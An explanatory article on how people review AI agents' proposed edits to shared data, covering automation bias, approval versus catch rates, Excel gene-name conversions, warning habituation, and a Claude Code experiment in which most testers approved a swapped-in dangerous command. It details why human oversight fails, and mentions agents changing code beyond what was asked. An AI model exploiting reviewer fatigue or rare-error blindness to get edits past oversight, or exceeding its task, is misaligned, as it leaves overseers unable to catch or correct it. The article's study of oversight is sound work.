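# How people review machine-generated edits to shared data before they take effect

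## What happens between a machine's proposal and a change to shared data?

A machine-generated edit is a change to data that software proposes or makes. The software may follow a fixed rule or a statistical model, or it may be an agent, an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by using tools, for instance to edit cells or run database commands. When other people also use the spreadsheet, database or record, organisations often have a person, the reviewer, decide whether a proposed edit takes effect, because software makes mistakes that a person may notice before they spread. Whether the reviewer notices them depends a good deal on when the review takes place and what the reviewer can see at that moment.

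### One edit, from request to rollback

Suppose a company keeps a customer table of 10,000 rows. Sales staff update it by hand, the accounts department draws invoices from it, and a monthly report counts customers by country. A manager asks an agent to clean up the addresses and fill in whatever is missing. The agent reads the table and proposes 1,000 edits, each to a single cell. Of these, 970 are right and 30 are wrong. (The figures are invented, to keep the arithmetic simple.)

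One of the 30 concerns a customer in Paris, Texas, whose country cell is empty. The agent proposes "France". The edit is still pending, so the table has not changed. A preview then shows what the edit would change. If the preview is a diff, it shows old and new values side by side or marks what is new, so the reviewer sees the empty cell become "France" next to "Paris". The edit can look sensible because the state column, which would reveal the mistake, may be off the screen.

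After the reviewer approves an edit, the software commits it, making it permanent and visible to other users. Before that, a database can hold the change in a transaction, or a team can test it on a staging copy. An error may not be detected until weeks after the commit, when, for example, a customer in Texas complains about French tax on an invoice. The company can then roll back the edit, which returns the data to its earlier state. Restoring the whole table would also erase everything the sales staff have entered since, so the company needs a record of the changed cell's previous value. Rollback does not correct invoices that have already been sent.

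A preview of edits also cannot reveal the errors that the agent missed, because it shows only the cells that the agent proposes to change. *Cleaning or Recalling?* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI data cleaners, therefore measures precision, the share of a cleaner's edits that set the right value, separately from recall, the share of the existing errors that it repairs. The agent in the example has a precision of 97%. If the table originally held 1,500 errors, the agent's recall is about 65%, and even a reviewer who checks all 1,000 edits perfectly will not learn of the 500 or more errors in cells that the agent left alone.

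### Plan, action, batch and result

A person can step in at many points along this path. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a paper on AI agents, mentions setting the goal, approving a plan, confirming a transaction, watching the work, inspecting the final product and investigating an incident. It notes that the person's information and workload differ at each point.

People can review a plan before any edit exists. The plan for the customer table might include the line "fill empty country cells from the name of the town", and a reviewer who remembers that there is a Paris in Texas can prevent many related errors with one comment. But a plan contains no values, so the reviewer cannot use it to find a mistake in row 812. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a workflow in which the agent reads a plan it intends to carry out and checks it for ambiguities. If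 a choice with real consequences remains open, the agent asks the user before starting any work that depends on the answer. The agent also runs a check before reporting back if it has carried out a plan, made ten tool calls or worked for five minutes.

Reviewing each action separately relies on the approval prompt, a request to allow or refuse one action before the software continues. Reviewers can consider every edit individually this way, but at 20 seconds each, 1,000 edits take more than five and a half hours. A single action can also make many edits, as when one database command changes 1,000 cells. If the prompt shows only the command, the reviewer has to work out what it will do.

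In batch review, the reviewer sees all 1,000 edits together before the commit and can sort and group them, so forty empty cells that all turn into "France" stand out. Seeing them together also tempts reviewers to check only a sample. If 3% of the edits are wrong, a random sample of 50 contains 1.5 wrong ones on average, but about one sample in five contains none, and the reviewer then approves the batch believing it is correct.

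Review of the result happens after the commit. Reviewers can use evidence that did not exist earlier, such as a report whose totals have jumped, but by then other people may have acted on the data. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* argues that if an agent asks only after it has done something irreversible, the person has been notified but has no control. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors from outputs alone, and argues for supervising agents while they work.

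*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports on interviews with 17 software developers experienced in using coding agents, held in July and August 2025. The developers set limits in advance, drew up plans with the agent and reviewed the finished code, but they rarely watched the agent work. Several treated the plan as an accurate account of what the agent had done. "I just look at the plan," one of them said. The developers also complained that when they asked an agent to fix one fault, it might change other parts of the code as well, so they felt they had to read everything again.

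Twelve of the 17 participants worked for the same company as the researchers, and most gave their agents small tasks, so the interviews do not show how common these habits are. The habits also concern code, so applying them to a customer table is a guess, though probably not an optimistic one, because developers can run tests on code that an agent has written, while few customer tables come with a test for whether a customer's location is correct.

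### Why the approval rate is a poor guide

The approval rate is the share of all proposals that reviewers accept. It is the easiest thing to measure about these reviews because software can log it automatically. The catch rate, the share of wrong or harmful proposals that reviewers refuse or correct, is harder to measure because somebody has to find out independently which proposals were wrong. Reviewers can also turn down a correct edit, which is called a wrongful refusal.

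Four imaginary reviewers of the customer table show how much these numbers can differ. For simplicity, each reviewer either accepts or refuses each edit.

| Reviewer | Wrong edits refused (of 30) | Correct edits refused (of 970) | Approval rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 30 | 0 | 97% | 100% |
| Never looks | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Refuses 30 edits at random | about 1 | about 29 | 97% | about 3% |
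| Catches most errors but is over-suspicious | 27 | 97 | 87.6% | 90% |

The perfect reviewer and the one who never looks differ by three percentage points. The perfect reviewer and the one who refuses at random do not differ at all. The reason is the base rate, the share of proposals that are wrong in the first place. Write *p* for that share, *c* for the catch rate and *w* for the share of correct edits that the reviewer wrongly refuses. Then

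approval rate = 1 − [*p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *w*].

When *p* is 0.03, going from catching no errors to catching all of them changes the approval rate by only 0.03. Wrongful refusals have a weight of 0.97, so they affect the rate far more. The fourth reviewer catches nine errors in ten, which is good by most standards, but 97 of that reviewer's 124 refusals are mistaken. A manager who looked only at the log might well conclude that this reviewer was the problem.

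The approval rate can therefore be high whether people review edits carefully or not at all. A rising rate also doesn't mean that the software has become more useful. In *A Benchmark and Framework for Evaluating Next Action Predictions in Spreadsheets* (Agrawal, Le and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 model suggested next steps to a simulated user who was building a spreadsheet. When the model made a suggestion after every user action, the simulated user accepted 20.0% of suggestions and saved 22.3% of the work. When it made one only after every eighth action, acceptance rose to 36.5% and the saving fell to 9.8%. A simulated user who accepted everything did 19.2% more work than without suggestions, because it had to undo all the wrong edits. The simulated users followed programmed rules and knew the finished spreadsheet, so the experiment isn't evidence about human attention, but it does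 show that acceptance and benefit can move in opposite directions in spreadsheets.

### What sharing adds

Because the customer table is shared, the 30 wrong edits affect other people's work in places that no preview displays. A formula on another sheet uses the country cell to pick a tax rate. The invoice total depends on that rate, and the quarterly accounts depend on the invoices. People have no reason to check those cells because nobody edited them directly.

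Whether anyone notices a wrong value also depends on what it looks like. If the agent had written "Frnace", some lookup would have failed and someone would have investigated. "France" passes every check of spelling and format. Yang and colleagues designed a test to produce errors of this kind. They took 57 well-known films and assigned each a director other than the real one, so that *Taken*, a 2008 film by Pierre Morel, was listed with Stanley Kubrick as its director. Four commercial models had to correct errors in the table and leave correct cells alone, with the assigned directors counting as correct. The models changed between 68% and 100% of the assigned directors to the real ones. When explicitly told to prefer the evidence in the table to their knowledge of the world, they changed between 0 and 23 of the 57.

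The set-up is artificial, since Morel really did direct *Taken*. The equivalent in a customer table would be a company that has asked for its invoices to go to an address other than its well-known headquarters. The headquarters address would then be wrong, but a reviewer would be likely to recognise and approve it. How often this would happen is uncertain. The same models made such changes far less often, in at most 14% of cases, when the tables listed the cities of hospitals and breweries instead of film directors. Yang and colleagues also caution against extending their results from public tables to private data.

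Sharing also means that the reviewer does the work of checking an edit, while other people bear the consequences if it is wrong. In this case, those people are the accounts department and the customer in Texas, who never saw the preview. A reviewer who hurries therefore saves time by putting others at risk, even without automation bias, the tendency to let automated output replace one's own checking.

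### Gene names and dates

The best-documented case of machine-generated edits in shared data involves no review. Biologists refer to genes by short symbols, some of which resemble dates. When researchers load a gene list into Microsoft's spreadsheet program Excel, a fixed rule turns SEPT2 into 2-Sep and MARCH1 into 1-Mar. The proposal and the change happen at the same instant, so no one can preview the edit or decide whether to accept it. Saving the file makes the change permanent. Researchers then publish these files alongside their papers, and others reuse them.

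Biologists have known since 2004 that Excel converts some gene names. Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta (2016), in *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature*, screened the supplementary Excel files of 18 journals from 2005 to 2015 and opened every suspicious file by hand. They found converted names in 704 (19.6%) of the 3,597 papers with gene lists in Excel. Checking for the error takes under a minute, because copying the column and sorting it brings the converted names to the top. Several files had errors in the first few lines, which suggested to Ziemann and colleagues that nobody had properly reviewed those files before publication.

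The 2016 paper attracted wide attention, and a follow-up tested whether the attention had helped. In *Gene name errors*, Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues (2021) found converted names in 3,436 of 11,117 papers published from 2014 to 2020, or 30.9%. The yearly figure stayed between 28% and 33%. The second study covered many more journals and also recognised gene names that had turned into five-digit numbers, which the first had missed, so the rise from 19.6% does not mean that authors had become more careless. Spreadsheets store a date as a count of days, and a converted gene name can appear as that number if someone later changes the format of the cell.

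Both percentages give the share of papers with at least one surviving error. They don't measure how often authors catch errors, because nobody knows how many conversions authors noticed and repaired before publishing. How much harm the errors did is disputed. Abeysooriya and colleagues acknowledge the argument that the errors make little difference to a paper's conclusions, but regard them as a symptom of silent errors in large spreadsheets more generally.

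Rollback was often difficult and sometimes impossible. Of the 987 damaged files that Ziemann and colleagues found, 166 had no other information from which to infer the original gene names. Some conversions also merge two genes into one, since both MARC1 and MARCH1 can become March 1. SSPsyGene, a shared gene database, guards against this by keeping the raw value next to each cleaned one, with a tag for the rule that changed it, so a user who sees SEPTIN9 can also see that the source file had 9-Sep.

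The HUGO Gene Nomenclature Committee, which assigns official gene symbols, eventually renamed 27 human genes because Excel was converting their symbols to dates. For example, Progress Educational Trust reported that MARCH1 became MARCHF1 and SEPT1 became SEPTIN1. The committee explained in *Genenames.org* that advising people to change their Excel settings could not have solved such a widespread problem. According to *The importance of being the HGNC*, users were often handling lists of tens of thousands of genes and did not know the conversion was happening. The new symbols do not correct old files or help with most other species, and they spread slowly. When the developers of *Gene Updater*, a repair tool, collected 81 files with gene symbols from journals published in June 2022, 28 of them (34.6%) still had date errors. The sample is small, but it gives no sign that the renaming quickly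 fixed the problem.

Microsoft announced in *Control data conversions in Excel* (2022) that users could switch off particular conversions and that the defaults would stay the same. Fifadra (2023), in *Control data conversions in Excel for Windows and Mac*, announced the broad release of this setting, along with an optional warning before Excel converts data in a plain-text table that someone is opening. The warning comes close to an approval prompt for the whole file. According to Microsoft's *Set automatic data conversions*, the setting preserves JAN1, but JAN-1 may still become a date. Several users commented under Fifadra's post that the conversions continued even with every option switched off. One described phone numbers that lost digits in Excel and were imported into a company's customer database before anyone noticed.

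Values that spreadsheets have converted to dates can become the standard for judging later edits. Researchers score data-cleaning software on Rayyan, a table of biomedical articles. Yang and colleagues found signs of spreadsheet conversion in its answer key, where page ranges such as 70-6 had become Jun-70. One AI cleaner earned credit for 461 repairs on this table, and 434 of them reproduced the key's faulty dates. Another model replaced a journal's identification number, which the table gave as Mar-22, with the number in the medical literature database PubMed, but it received no credit because the key has 22-Mar.

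## Why do people accept automated output that they could have checked?

A reviewer who scrolled sideways in the customer table would see "Texas" in the state column and reject the agent's entry of "France". Psychologists have studied such failures to check since the 1990s, at first mostly in flight simulators. They divide errors caused by automation bias into two types. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the automated system did not flag it. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong automated advice, either without checking it against other available information or despite contradicting information.

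Approving "France" is an error of commission. Overlooking a wrong postcode in a row the agent left alone is an error of omission if the reviewer would have noticed it when working through the table without an agent. People also miss things when no machine is involved, so an experiment on automation bias needs a comparison group that works unaided.

### The flight-simulator experiment

The best-known experiment with such a group is in Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, appears to describe the same experiment in detail. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They focused mostly on keeping a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, but also had to press the right button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. There were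 100 of these events in all.

Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and gave directions. The experimenters warned them that the aid could miss events or give wrong directions, and said that the gauges and the map were always right. The aid failed to announce six events. Students who had it missed 2.44 of those six on average (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). On six other occasions the aid gave directions that the gauges or the map contradicted, and the students followed 3.92 of them on average (65%). Only one student followed none of the wrong directions, and 23% followed all six.

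Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) took these results as a warning about modern cockpits. But the students with the aid also got more events right overall, as the average scores show. (The unaided group's score for the third row comes from subtracting its other scores from its total.)

| Events | Correct with aid | Correct without aid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
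| 88 where the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 | +11.18 |
| 6 that the aid did not announce | 3.56 | 5.82 | −2.26 |
| 6 where the aid gave wrong directions | 2.08 | about 6 | −3.93 |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 | +4.99 |

The aid therefore helped on balance, but only because the calculation counts all mistakes equally. If mistakes on the 12 events where the aid failed had counted twice as much as the others, the aid would have done more harm than good.

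The students thought the aid announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, so overestimating its accuracy doesn't explain their errors. Those who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of omission (a correlation of 0.44) and commission (0.66). These correlations come from a questionnaire that 39 students answered afterwards, so they can't show whether the attitude or the errors came first.

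### Attention and complacency

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) proposed that attention links automation bias to complacency, which means monitoring an automated system too little to notice its failures. Complacency appears mainly when people have other things to do at the same time and shift their attention away from whatever the machine seems to be handling well. The machine is usually right, so skipping a check usually saves time and does no harm, and each time this happens, the next check becomes less likely. The person understands the situation less and less, but this has no visible effect until the machine fails. Parasuraman and Manzey found these effects in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that practice alone does not remove them.

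In an earlier experiment that fits this account (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), participants flew a simulator while an automated system monitored the engines. They missed many more of the system's failures when its reliability had stayed constant than when it had alternated between high and low, but only if they had other tasks to do. A reviewer who approves an agent's edits between emails is in a similar position, although a proposed edit, unlike an engine reading, stays on the screen.

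Attention also involves more than where people look. Parasuraman and Manzey discussed experiments in which participants looked at the correct readings and still followed advice that contradicted them. A reviewer might likewise see "Texas" and approve "France" anyway. Goddard, in a 2012 thesis on computer advice for doctors, described a study by Skitka and colleagues that traced omission errors to lapses in vigilance, and commission errors partly to people failing to take information into account and partly to their belief that the machine had better judgement. Other studies Goddard reviewed found that time pressure reduced cross-checking, that people relied on aids more when tasks were difficult, and that experience with the task generally reduced this reliance.

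Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the word "over-reliance" because it can misrepresent the causes of these errors. Organisations then tend to respond with training or new procedures, which address only some of those causes. Telling reviewers to be less trusting, for example, would not help someone who never saw the state column.

The size of the effect varies widely between studies. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) systematically reviewed 74 studies from healthcare, aviation and other fields. In their pooled results on clinical decision support, which is software that advises doctors, wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. This increase is relative, so if doctors without advice got 20 of 100 cases wrong, doctors given wrong advice on the same cases would get about 25 wrong. The figure doesn't measure whether the software helps overall, because it leaves out cases where the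 advice is right.

### Experiments with AI advice

Some experiments with apparent AI advice have found much larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These figures compare right advice with wrong advice, not with no advice, so the gap combines the benefit of good suggestions with the harm of bad ones.

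Language models give their advice in fluent prose. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites studies in which users took ChatGPT's fluency, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians who used a language model showed automation bias in their diagnoses when the model was wrong.

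In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants judged AI-generated answers, 70% of which were correct, using one of three kinds of supporting information. The kind of information did not significantly affect how accurately they judged the answers. But participants whose supporting information came from a language model accepted more answers and reported more trust in the AI that produced them. Across all participants, trust and acceptance correlated at 0.57.

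*To Believe or Not To Believe* treats accepting about 70% of the answers as appropriate, since 70% of them were correct. But people could reach that rate by accepting answers at random, so, like the approval rate, it doesn't show whether they judged carefully. The experiment also measured accuracy on the wrong answers.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), by contrast, found automation bias rates of only 3.9% and 9.0% in its two samples, people at the US Military Academy at West Point and members of the general public. Participants made an identification, received advice and could then change their minds. In both samples, they rejected correct advice significantly more often than they followed incorrect advice. The experiment measured only errors of commission.

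Part of the difference may come from the order of events. Participants in *What is Human in Judgment?* committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas someone reviewing a machine-generated edit usually sees the machine's answer first. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* notes that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. No one in these experiments was reviewing edits to a shared table, but a diff shows the machine's answer first, and that order seems to encourage agreement.

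### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that accepting wrong output is often a strategic choice, not an unavoidable flaw in human thinking. On their account, people weigh, not necessarily consciously, the effort of doing or checking a task against what they gain from getting it right. If checking an explanation takes about as much work as doing the task, people will often skip both and accept the answer. This could explain why many earlier experiments found that explanations did not make people better at rejecting wrong AI answers.

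They tested the idea in five studies with 731 participants. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The mazes were grids of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. Some participants saw only the suggested exit. Others also saw the AI's proposed route highlighted, and that route ran through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. Overreliance was the share of wrong suggestions that participants accepted, which is one minus the catch rate.

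Without a highlighted route, participants accepted more wrong suggestions in the medium mazes than in the easy ones. The highlighted route made no clear difference in the easy and medium mazes but reduced overreliance in the hard ones, where it saved the most work. When the route came as a list of words such as "left, up, right", which participants had to trace for themselves, overreliance was no lower than with no explanation. Raising the bonus for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance.

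In one version of the maze task, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and participants accepted none of the wrong suggestions. Only 15 people saw that version, and the result depends on an explanation that exposes the error. Software that could mark its own errors so reliably could leave them out. An agent that wrongly proposes "France" is more likely to explain that Paris is the capital of France, which is true but doesn't help the reviewer catch the error. Still, the maze results suggest that putting the state column next to the proposed edit would help more than adding a paragraph of reasoning.

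Effort also seems to matter in tasks closer to data review. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work. Participants with more favourable attitudes towards AI also corrected fewer wrong suggestions, so effort isn't the whole explanation.

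The cost-benefit account can be written as an inequality. Let *p* be the probability that an edit is wrong, *c* the chance that a check reveals the error if there is one, *L* the loss from a wrong edit that gets through, and *V* the verification cost, which is the time and effort needed to find out whether the edit is right. Checking pays when

*p* × *c* × *L* > *V*.

In the customer table, 3% of the proposed edits are wrong. Suppose that a 20-second check reveals 80% of errors, that correcting a wrong country costs the company $50, and that the reviewer's time costs $36 an hour, or one cent a second. One check then costs $0.20 and saves 0.03 × 0.8 × $50 = $1.20 on average. Checking all 1,000 edits is clearly worthwhile for the company, because it costs $200 and prevents 24 of the 30 errors, saving $1,200 in corrections.

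Checking may still not be worthwhile for the reviewer, because the accounts department and the customer bear most of the $50 loss. If *s* is the reviewer's share of the loss, checking is worthwhile for the reviewer only when *p* × *c* × *s* × *L* > *V*. With these numbers, *s* has to exceed one sixth, or about $8.33 of the $50.

| Case | Average saving per check | Cost of the check | Does it pay? |
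|---|---|---|---|
| 3% of edits wrong, full loss of $50 counts | $1.20 | $0.20 | Yes |
| 3% wrong, reviewer bears $8 of the loss | $0.19 | $0.20 | No |
| 0.3% wrong, full loss of $50 counts | $0.12 | $0.20 | No |
| 0.3% wrong, loss of $5,000 | $12.00 | $0.20 | Yes |

The second case may also explain why people glance at edits instead of fully checking or ignoring them. Suppose a two-second glance reveals one error in ten. For a reviewer with $8 at stake, the glance costs two cents and saves 2.4 cents on average, so it is worthwhile even though the full check is not. The company gains a net 13 cents from the glance, compared with a dollar from the full check.

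The inequality leaves out wrongful refusals. If *w* is the share of correct edits that a reviewer refuses, and each such refusal costs *F*, then the right-hand side becomes *V* + (1 − *p*) × *w* × *F*. A suspicious reviewer who refuses one correct edit in ten, at a cost of $1 each, adds about 10 cents to the cost of every check. The first check in the table would still be worth making, but this cost is not always small, as the results of *What is Human in Judgment?* show.

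Raising the stakes for the reviewer doesn't necessarily lead to more checking, either. The maze bonus rewarded correct answers, but at work people may care more about avoiding blame. Goddard describes an experiment by Gomaa (2008) in which 118 audit practitioners relied more on a decision aid when the risk of litigation was high. When their clients' internal controls were also weak, they relied on it more even though they were less confident in the quality of their own judgements, possibly because following an approved tool is easier to defend than overruling it. If reviewers of shared data think the same way, making them personally liable could lead them to approve more edits.

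### Rare errors and long sessions

As software improves, *p* falls and checking becomes less worthwhile, but *c* can fall too. In visual search, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools among other objects on a cluttered background. Searchers missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

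One reason is that people learn when to give up. Someone who finds nothing in display after display can stop a little sooner each time without making a mistake. In the experiment with rare targets, people eventually stopped searching in less time than they needed, on average, to find a target. People also come to expect to find nothing, so they need stronger evidence before they report a target.

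How far this effect applies outside the laboratory depends on the task. When Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let searchers take back a response they had just made, the effect largely disappeared, which suggests that some misses came from people responding too automatically and pressing the wrong key. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that the effect persisted in a more difficult search of simulated X-ray images of luggage. Reviewing a table differs from both tasks because the reviewer can't recognize a wrong country just by looking at it and has to compare it with something else.

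If the 2005 miss rates did apply to 1,000 proposed edits, a reviewer would miss 16 errors from an agent that made 100, and 3 from a better agent that made 10. The agent's tenfold improvement would therefore reduce the errors in the shared table only about fivefold. For the same reason, the catch rates in the experiments on AI advice may be higher than those of someone reviewing edits from an agent that errs 3% of the time. The simulated AI was wrong in 20% of the mazes, in 30% of the later mammograms and in 30% of the answers in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, so participants met errors much more often than that reviewer would.

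People also detect fewer signals the longer they keep watch, an effect called vigilance decline. Mackworth (1948) studied it for the Royal Air Force, whose radar operators had been missing submarines on long patrols. For two hours, participants watched a pointer move around a blank dial in small, regular steps and had to respond to occasional jumps of twice the usual distance. They missed about 16% of these jumps in the first half-hour and between 26% and 28% in each half-hour after that, so most of the decline happened early.

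Checking every proposed edit in the customer table would take far longer than one of Mackworth's sessions. The comparison isn't exact, because the double jump that his participants watched for was over in a moment, whereas a reviewer can look at an edit for as long as necessary and take breaks. But Mackworth's participants had only one thing to watch and knew that signals would come. Repeated requests for approval can also weaken a person's response to the requests themselves, an effect called habituation that has its own literature.

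### Is it rational to rely on a system that is usually right?

People rely on calculators, maps and colleagues without checking everything, and they would get little done otherwise. If an agent is right 99.7% of the time and its mistakes cost $50, then under the inequality, approving its edits unchecked is the better choice. Some wrong edits will get through, and approving them will look careless to anyone who sees only those edits. Participants in the study by Vasconcelos and colleagues relied less on the AI when checking was easier or paid better, which they would not have done if they could not help deferring to machines.

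But the flight-simulator results don't fit easily with the idea that people sensibly give up some accuracy to save effort. If the students had skipped checks to concentrate on the joystick task, those with the aid should have tracked the target better. The two groups didn't differ significantly in tracking, and they reported equal effort. The aid did help with the events it handled correctly, but Skitka's data show no sign that the students gained anything by neglecting the gauges when it failed.

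The rational case also assumes that the reviewer's ability to check stays the same. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* draws on Bainbridge's 1983 argument that the more an automated system does, the less practice and knowledge its operators have when they need to step in. A sales manager who used to clean the customer table by hand would probably know that the company had a client in Paris, Texas, but might not know this after two years of approving an agent's edits. Even if each approval was reasonable by itself, the manager would now catch a smaller share of the errors.

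A record of what people accepted is not enough to tell justified trust from neglect. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) separates scepticism about an AI's output, verification of it and reliance on it, and sorts earlier studies by which of these they measured. It lists a maze-solving experiment with simulated AI advice as measuring only reliance. Such an experiment records whether people accepted a wrong exit but not whether they traced the route first, so its results don't distinguish people who checked and were fooled from people who never checked.

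A better test for the customer table would give some reviewers the agent's proposals and ask others to fill in the same empty cells themselves. If the second group wrote "United States" for the customer in Texas and the first approved "France", the proposals would have kept the first group from using what they knew. The test should also vary the stakes and the agent's error rate, and record whether reviewers opened the state column. Reviewers whose trust is justified would check bank details more often than salutations, and would check more when errors became common. Reviewers who were neglecting the task would approve everything at the same speed. If reviewers closely checked only the edits whose errors they would have to deal with themselves, their trust would be rational for them but bad for the company.

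## Do people read approval prompts or click through them?

Much of the research on habituation to on-screen requests concerns consent dialogs, app permissions and browser warnings. These are older than AI agents, but they are a lot like approval prompts because they interrupt people who are trying to do something else and can be dismissed with a click or two.

### Dialogs, permissions and browser warnings

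In *Trained to accept?* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell showed 80,000 users of an online privacy tool different versions of a consent dialog. The more the dialog looked like a software licence agreement, the more blindly users accepted it, presumably because they had already clicked through so many of those. People can therefore bring habits from an old kind of prompt to a new one.

Just before installing an app, Android phones in 2011 listed everything it requested access to, and users could either accept the whole list or cancel. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, surveyed 308 Android users and observed and interviewed another 25 in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the list during an installation. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant. Most respondents said they had at least once decided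 against an app because of its permissions, but only 20% of the laboratory participants could give details of such an occasion. This gap is a reason to be cautious about surveys that ask people how careful they are.

People heed some browser warnings much more often than others. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded responses to more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Warnings about malicious or fraudulent websites were almost always right, and users continued past between 9% and 23% of them. They continued past 33.0% of Firefox's warnings about insecure connections and 70.2% of Chrome's. Connection warnings often have harmless causes, such as a badly configured website, so some of these users may have decided sensibly. But 47% of the Chrome users who continued did so within 1.5 seconds, which left little time to weigh the risk.

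Part of the difference between the browsers may come from how often each one showed a warning. By default, Firefox saved a user's decision to accept a site, while Chrome repeated the warning on every visit. Akhawe and Felt imagine someone who turns back from one suspicious site and visits another nine times. This person would ignore one of the two warnings Firefox showed, a click-through rate of 50%, and nine of the ten Chrome showed, a rate of 90%, despite making the same two choices in both browsers. An approval rate therefore depends partly on how often the software repeats a prompt.

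The design of a warning also affects whether people heed it. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015), in *Improving SSL Warnings*, report that the look of the warnings explained between a third and a half of the difference between the browsers. They then redesigned Chrome's warning with shorter, simpler text, a bright blue button for the safe choice and a plain grey link for continuing. After the release, the share of warnings that users heeded rose from 37% to 62%. Users still understood the warning poorly, so the new design steered them towards safety without improving their judgement of the risk. Steering is useful when one choice is nearly always safer. But most of an agent's requests are harmless, so a prompt that steered reviewers towards refusal would also make them reject many correct edits.

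### How attention fades

In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) measured habituation more directly. Participants looked at security warnings on each day of a working week while a scanner recorded their brain activity and an eye tracker followed their gaze. The brain responds less to an image it has seen before, and the researchers used this drop to measure habituation. Attention to the warnings declined over the week and recovered only partly overnight. Warnings that kept changing their appearance, for example by turning red or jiggling, lost attention more slowly.

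To see how people act on real warnings, which a brain scan doesn't show, the researchers also ran a three-week experiment in which people saw permission warnings as they installed apps on their own devices. According to Temple University's *Tuning out security warnings*, nearly 80% of those who saw warnings whose design changed were still behaving safely by the end, compared with 55% of those who saw the same design each time.

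An earlier experiment that Vance and colleagues describe is closer to approving an agent's actions. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues (2013) showed people the same dialog repeatedly in quick succession and then changed its contents. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. In a follow-up, showing the dialog more frequently cut the share who noticed to about a third. People in these experiments had learned to expect the next dialog to be like the last one, and a reviewer can learn to expect the same after a long run of harmless requests.

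### The experiment with one dangerous command

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask by default for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how this leads to approval fatigue, in which people approve less carefully after many requests. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that a classifier, a model that judges whether an action is dangerous, would make most of these decisions by default on most of its plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change with an experiment on how well people had been making these decisions.

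A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to work with the agent in a test environment and approve or refuse its requests. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not which behaviour was being studied. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's response. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no harm.

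The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often one caught what the other missed, which is enough to fill in the whole table.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

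The testers caught only 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with about 15% of those it blocked. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the catch rate to 89.6%, barely higher than the classifier's alone. Someone who saw only a few selected requests might pay more attention to them than these testers did.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. This looks like habituation and fits the laboratory findings. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late groups were different people, and Anthropic does not report how the vendor chose when to make the swap. If testers who clicked quickly reached more prompts, the late group would have contained more careless people from the start.

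Fatigue within the session also cannot explain most of the failures, because about 83% of the testers who saw the command early approved it too. They may have brought habits from other software, like the users in Böhme and Köpsell's experiment. They may not have understood the command, or may have thought nothing in a test environment mattered. In any of these cases, asking for fewer approvals per session would help much less than the drop from 17% to 5% suggests.

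### How far the 13.6% applies elsewhere

With over a thousand testers, chance alone would move the catch rate by only about two percentage points either way. The greater uncertainty is how well the set-up represents ordinary work. The testers were not working on their own projects, so their share of the loss from a destroyed file, as used in the previous section's inequality, was close to zero. Even a quick check may not have seemed worth the effort.

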